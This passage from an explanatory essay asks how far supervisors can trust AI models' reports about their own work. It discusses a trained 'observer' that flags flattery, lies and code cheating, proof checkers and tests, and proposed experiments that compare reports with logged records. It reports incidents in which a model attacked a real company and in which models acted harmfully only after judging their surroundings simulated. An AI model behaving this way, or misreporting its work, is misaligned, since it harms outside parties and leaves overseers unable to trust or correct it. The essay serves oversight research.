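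Accurate reports don't guarantee good behaviour either. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it.

### Why imperfect reports can still be useful

Supporters of shared control can reply that these are mostly ordinary mistakes, like those of an overworked or overoptimistic colleague, and that organisations have long checked such colleagues' reports and used them. A report can be useful without being fully reliable. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, for example, the AI's confidence identified sentences on which people did better, though it was much less helpful in the later studies.

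Training can also make a model's reports about itself more accurate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes adding a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The observer answers questions about what the model did or would do, and training rewards it only for matching the model's actual behaviour. The researchers then tested whether it could recognise flattery, lies, cheating on code and similar behaviour in records it had not seen. They scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a good one:

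| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |
| Another model reading the record | 0.828 |
| Training the model to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| The observer | 0.907 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so even direct questions gave some information. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored below 0.7, which suggests the observer benefited from sharing the model's internal workings.

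A supervisor could use such an observer to choose which records to examine, but she couldn't rely on it alone. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records contain bad behaviour and that scores for good and bad records follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 80 of the bad records, a method with an AUROC of 0.907 would raise about 1,500 false alarms, while asking the model directly would raise about 4,000. The researchers tested the observer on only one fairly small model.

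It is better, where possible, to check a model's work directly than to depend on its report. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the rules, regardless of the model's confidence or honesty. A supervisor can also run a program's tests herself instead of accepting the model's statement that they passed. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many evaluations have found that agents can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify.

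These checks have limits. A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to decide whether it is the right statement. An engineer might prove that a car's software always brakes for an obstacle its sensors detect, but the proof doesn't cover obstacles the sensors miss. Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only some cases, and Wen and colleagues' judges accepted wrong programs that had passed all their tests.

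The AISI researchers count proofs and experimental code as tasks with clear standards of success. They are concerned about the judgements that remain, such as which experiments to run and what the results mean for safety. Automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of reports people have to trust, but many of the most important conclusions still depend on judgements that no program can check.

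### Comparing reports with records

Researchers could measure how reliable reports are by giving current models long tasks while a separate program records every step. Some tasks should be impossible, so that an accurate report would have to include a failure. Independent experts would compare each report with the record, counting both false statements and omissions that would change a reader's conclusion. The case for relying on reports would be stronger if they remained accurate as tasks became harder and when the model was given evidence that nobody would check. If accuracy fell in either situation, supervisors would have less reason to trust reports on difficult or unchecked tasks, where they most need them.

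Another experiment could test whether training on approval still makes errors harder to catch. Researchers would train one copy of a modern model on human approval, another on approval from people with AI help, and a third on verified correctness. Judges with a realistic amount of time would then assess the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If judges accept 30% of one copy's wrong answers and 40% of another's, the researchers would need about 360 wrong answers from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the approval-trained copies were no more misleading than the other, the AISI argument would lose much of its support. If the difference grew with more training or more capable models, approval would be a poor safeguard, and the results for the copy trained on AI-assisted approval would show whether better supervision could fix the problem.

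For research that is harder to judge, the AISI researchers suggest using projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that they know how each project turned out but the model does not. They also propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another use AI to find them.

Good results in any of these tests might not carry over to ordinary use, because a model might behave differently when it judges a situation to be real. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Developers would therefore also need to let independent experts compare the models' reports with records from a random sample of their real work.
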